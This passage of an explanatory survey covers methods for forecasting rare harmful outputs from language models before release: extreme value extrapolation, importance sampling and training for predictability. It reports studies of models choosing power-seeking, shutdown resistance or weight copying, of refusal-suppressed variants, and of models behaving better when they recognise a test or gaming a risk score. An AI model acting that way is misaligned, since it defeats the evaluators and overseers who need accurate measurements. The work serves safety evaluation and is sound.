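The original paper prints log *n* − *b* in the last line, which appears to be a slip. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with a plus sign.

Suppose one query in 100 scores above −2.0 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5. If we take base-10 logarithms of the rarity, the line through these two points has *a* = −2 and *b* = −6, so ψ = (log₁₀ *n* − 6)/2. The score rises by 0.5 each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

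| How rare the query is | Score ψ | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.0006 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 0.011 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 0.07 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 0.19 | Forecast |

(With the minus sign, the formula would give a score of 5 for one query in 10,000, or a probability of 0.99.)

If this line holds for the riskiest tenth of queries and the rest are practically harmless, an evaluator who samples one reply to each of 1,000 queries has about a 94% chance of seeing no failures. But 100,000 queries in real use would produce about six failures on average, most of them from the hundreds of moderately risky queries rather than the single worst one.

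The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest of many values follows one of three patterns. One is the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of exceeding *x* is 1 − e^(−ε), where ε = e^(−(*x* − μ)/β) and the constants μ and β set the distribution's position and spread. When *x* is large, ε is small and 1 − e^(−ε) is almost equal to ε, so the logarithm of the chance is approximately −(*x* − μ)/β, which is a straight line. A model's scores may not follow this pattern, so evaluators have to check it against data. The tail here describes how likely a query is to cause a failure, whereas the tails in the previous section described how much harm a failure does.

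### How accurate the forecasts were

Anthropic tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and for earlier versions of both that had not had safety training.

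The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It did better with larger test sets, reaching 86% when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. Some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error was a factor of about 50. An error this large can matter little here, because most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is usually tiny. The average absolute errors were all below two percentage points.

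For comparison, the researchers fitted a log-normal model, which uses all the scores instead of only the ten highest. It underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. An unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, so the straight line tends to overestimate. This is the safer error, because underestimates give false reassurance.

Schwarzer and Niekum attribute part of this tendency to how the method assigns rarities. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but by chance that score is sometimes much rarer, which makes the forecast too high on average. Other ways of assigning rarities can remove this bias but not the random error. In the example above, a score of −1.6 instead of −1.5 at one in 1,000 would have lowered the forecast for one in 100,000 from 0.19 to 0.11, and a score of −1.4 would have raised it to 0.30.

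The most realistic test sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a keyword that useful instructions would contain. The worst-query forecast was typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. It predicted 75% of the cases in which a later query had an elicitation probability above 50% but no test query did, though this figure doesn't account for false alarms.

The other main experiment covered three kinds of misaligned action: seeking power, resisting shutdown and copying the model's weights or other important information elsewhere. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They gave the same model these instructions and multiple-choice questions that each had one misaligned answer. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose the misaligned answer were off by an average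 of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal model. The advantage was smaller, at 14 points compared with 18, when no test query had reached 50%, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. Choosing a misaligned answer is also weak evidence that a model would take the action.

Forecasting can need many more runs than an ordinary test. Sampling 100 replies to each of 1,000 queries takes 100,000 runs. That is affordable for short answers but would cost almost $200,000 at the agent leaderboard's average price. Even then, a query whose failure probability *p* is 0.0006 would show no failures 94% of the time, so the evaluator would estimate *p* as zero and have no usable score for that query.

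### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can measure small probabilities with fewer runs. The evaluator samples from an altered version of the model that fails often, then gives each failure less weight to correct for the alteration. If *x* is a reply, the weight is

weight = (chance of *x* from the real model) / (chance of *x* from the altered model)

The estimate of *p* is the sum of the weights of all the failures, divided by the number of replies sampled.

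Suppose the real model gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, and an altered version gives it once in five. Each harmful reply from the altered version therefore gets a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. Among 500 replies from the altered version, about 100 will be harmful, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which matches the real model's rate. With 500 replies from the real model, the evaluator would see no failures 95% of the time.

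The estimate can go wrong if the altered model fails in different ways from the real one. Suppose the real model's harmful replies are of two kinds, with probabilities of 0.00008 and 0.00002. The altered model gives the first kind in 16% of replies but the second in only 0.01%. In 95% of experiments with 500 replies, the second kind never appears and the estimate is about 0.00008. In most of the others it appears once, with a weight of 0.2, and the estimate jumps to about 0.0005. Over many experiments the estimates average to the true value of 0.0001, but most of them are too low.

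*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) began this line of research for language models. Wu and Hilton estimated the chance that a random input would make a very small model produce a particular next word, where the true probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, and they checked the estimates against 4.3 billion random inputs. Importance sampling, which here meant searching for inputs that favoured the word, beat methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity, and both beat ordinary sampling.

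Estimating a behaviour's probability by searching for inputs that cause it fails when the search can't find any. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, but the code's probability is easy to calculate by treating the codes as random. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that importance sampling often gives estimates of zero for the rarest outputs, which, taken literally, would mean those outputs are impossible.

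In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often models with up to about 14 billion parameters give harmful replies. They made each model less safe by adding to its internal activity a pattern that discourages refusal. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

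They also showed that testing one reply per request can miss many requests that a model will sometimes comply with. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6% of them. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, it complied at least once with 74%. Rewording a request could also change the probability enormously. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of answering one request about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance of answering a paraphrase. An evaluator who measures *p* very precisely for one wording may therefore know little about its value for another.

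Angell and colleagues then used measurements on 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. However, they split the requests at random, so different wordings of the same request could appear in both groups. This made the test easier than predicting the response to a new kind of request.

Their method needs access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators rarely have. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid building an unsafe model but still use the real model's internal activity. They pause the model partway through its replies and make extra copies of those that seem to be heading towards a failure. Suppose two of 100 unfinished replies look worrying, together representing 2% of the probability. The evaluator makes 50 copies from them, each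 representing 0.04%, and keeps 50 of the other replies to represent the remaining 98%. If five of the worrying copies end in failure and no other replies do, the estimate is 5 × 0.04% = 0.2%. Poor guesses about which replies will fail waste runs, but the estimate is still right on average.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviours using only a model's replies to prompts. They break a rare event into more common stages. If one prompt in ten produces a long reply, one in ten of those produces a very long reply, and one in ten of those produces an extremely long reply, the probability of an extremely long reply is one in 1,000. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long output. But they generated the prompts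 from random numbers, and the estimates changed substantially when they generated the prompts differently. They warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

Schwarzer and Niekum object that importance sampling may be dangerous even in a test, because it deliberately causes many severe failures. Harmful text can be kept in a log file, but an agent made more willing to attack computers might do real damage. Extrapolating from near misses avoids most of this risk, but it relies on the straight-line trend continuing.

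### Training models to be easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the straight line fits it better. During training, they repeatedly split a large collection of tasks into a small test set and a large set that stands in for real use. They forecast the worst scores in the large set from the small one, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

In the main language experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were unusually effective attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while the larger set of 891 usually contained at least one. The new training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training reduced it by a factor of less than six, although it made the password about as hard to extract. In a second experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in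 a simple grid while avoiding traps. The new training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training did just as well, reducing it by a factor of 15.

This training changes the model, which is harmless if the developer tests and releases the changed version. However, it can make a model more predictable without making it safer. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without safeguards, the forecasts improved, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising a risk score.

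A model could also learn to lower its score while misbehaving in some other way. The score measured only whether the first word of the reply was the password, so the model could have learned to reveal it later in the reply. To check, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from a larger model before and after training. It leaked the password 388 times before training, including 170 times after the first word, and never leaked it after training. The training also improved forecasts from five methods that it hadn't used.

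These checks are encouraging, but nobody has tried the method on models above 8 billion parameters, and a leaked password is easy to recognise. It would be harder to tell whether a model had stopped deceiving users altogether or only in ways the score detects. A developer who trains against a risk score should therefore leave the release forecast to an evaluator who uses a different score and private queries.

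### When the line misleads

An evaluator can test the straight line by fitting it to 1,000 queries and checking it against another 10,000. This can reveal a curve in the data, but not a kind of query missing from both samples. Suppose one real query in 20,000 is of a kind that causes a failure 90% of the time. A test set of 1,000 has a 95% chance of containing none of these, and the line could fit the other queries perfectly. But 100,000 real queries would include about five of them, so the worst query would have a *p* of 0.9 instead of the 0.19 forecast earlier.

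Something like this may happen with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took public chat messages marked as toxic and forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11 models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. In the original study, forecasts tended to be too high. One AI model had written all the queries for a substance from the same instructions, so they were probably more alike than messages from thousands of people.

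The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source. Williams and colleagues replay old ChatGPT conversations with new models. They found that the rate of a misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. When they replaced recent private conversations with public ones from 2023 and 2024, their average forecast error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. They were forecasting average rates, and the worst queries can change much more. In the password experiment, drawing the test set only from the mildest family of attacks more than quadrupled the squared error.

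Adaptive attackers deliberately break this assumption. The line can predict the worst of 100,000 queries that people write independently, but an attacker who learns from each attempt may find a far more dangerous query in 100 tries. Attackers can also repeat a query, and one with a *p* of 0.07 would succeed at least once in 50 attempts about 97% of the time. To test for misuse, an evaluator should therefore have skilled attackers search for dangerous queries, then measure *p* for the most dangerous ones they find.

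If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, every measured *p* will be too low, and extrapolating from those values won't correct the error. Replaying real conversations helps because they are harder to recognise as tests. When asked to tell tests from real use, a model labelled at least 98.9% of the traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. Wu and Hilton suggest that evaluators could define a range of inputs wide enough to include anything the model might meet in real use, then estimate the chance of a catastrophe across that range. Current methods are far from able to do this for a large model.

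### Moving the budget

Forecasts are most useful for choosing between behaviours that have produced no failures. Suppose two equally harmful behaviours have each produced no failures in 1,000 single-reply tests, and the evaluator then measures their elicitation probabilities.

| How rare the query is | Behaviour A | Behaviour B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.0006 | 0.017 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.011 | 0.026 |
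| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 0.19 | 0.05 |

Behaviour B looks worse in the tests, but the risk from A rises faster with the number of queries and overtakes the risk from B at about 3,000. If the model will receive 100,000 queries of each kind, the evaluator should first investigate A's worst queries by sampling more replies to them, writing variations and looking for what they have in common. If the model will receive only 1,000 of each kind, the evaluator should start with B.

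Anthropic tested forecasts on a similar choice, between using a cheap model to write many attacks and spending the same money on a better model that writes 10 to 100 times fewer. Across 223 comparisons, choosing by forecast identified the model that would find the more dangerous query 63% of the time, against 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the true difference was more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. That accuracy is enough to help settle a close decision about where to search next, but a release decision needs stronger evidence.

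Evaluators should act more readily on a high forecast than on a low one. A high forecast directs them to specific queries, and if it is wrong, they waste some tests. A low forecast could be wrong because the test set lacks a dangerous kind of query, an attacker adapts or the model recognises the test, and sampling more replies to the same queries would not correct any of these errors. Evaluators should therefore keep the minimum quota for a severe behaviour even when its forecast is low, and use that quota for queries from new sources.

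The choice of estimator should also depend on whether overestimates or underestimates would do more harm. Parulekar and Liu compared a method with little bias to one that tends to overestimate. The low-bias method usually did better when they penalised both kinds of error about equally, but the other could do better when they penalised underestimates heavily. For a behaviour that could kill people, an evaluator might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate, provided there is money to investigate the extra false alarms.

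After release, developers can update the forecast with real queries, which makes unrepresentative tests less of a problem. Anthropic suggests tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far and using the fitted line to predict how much longer the model can run at low risk. A developer could combine this with a staged release, increasing use tenfold only when the forecast for the next stage is acceptable and the previous forecast was accurate.
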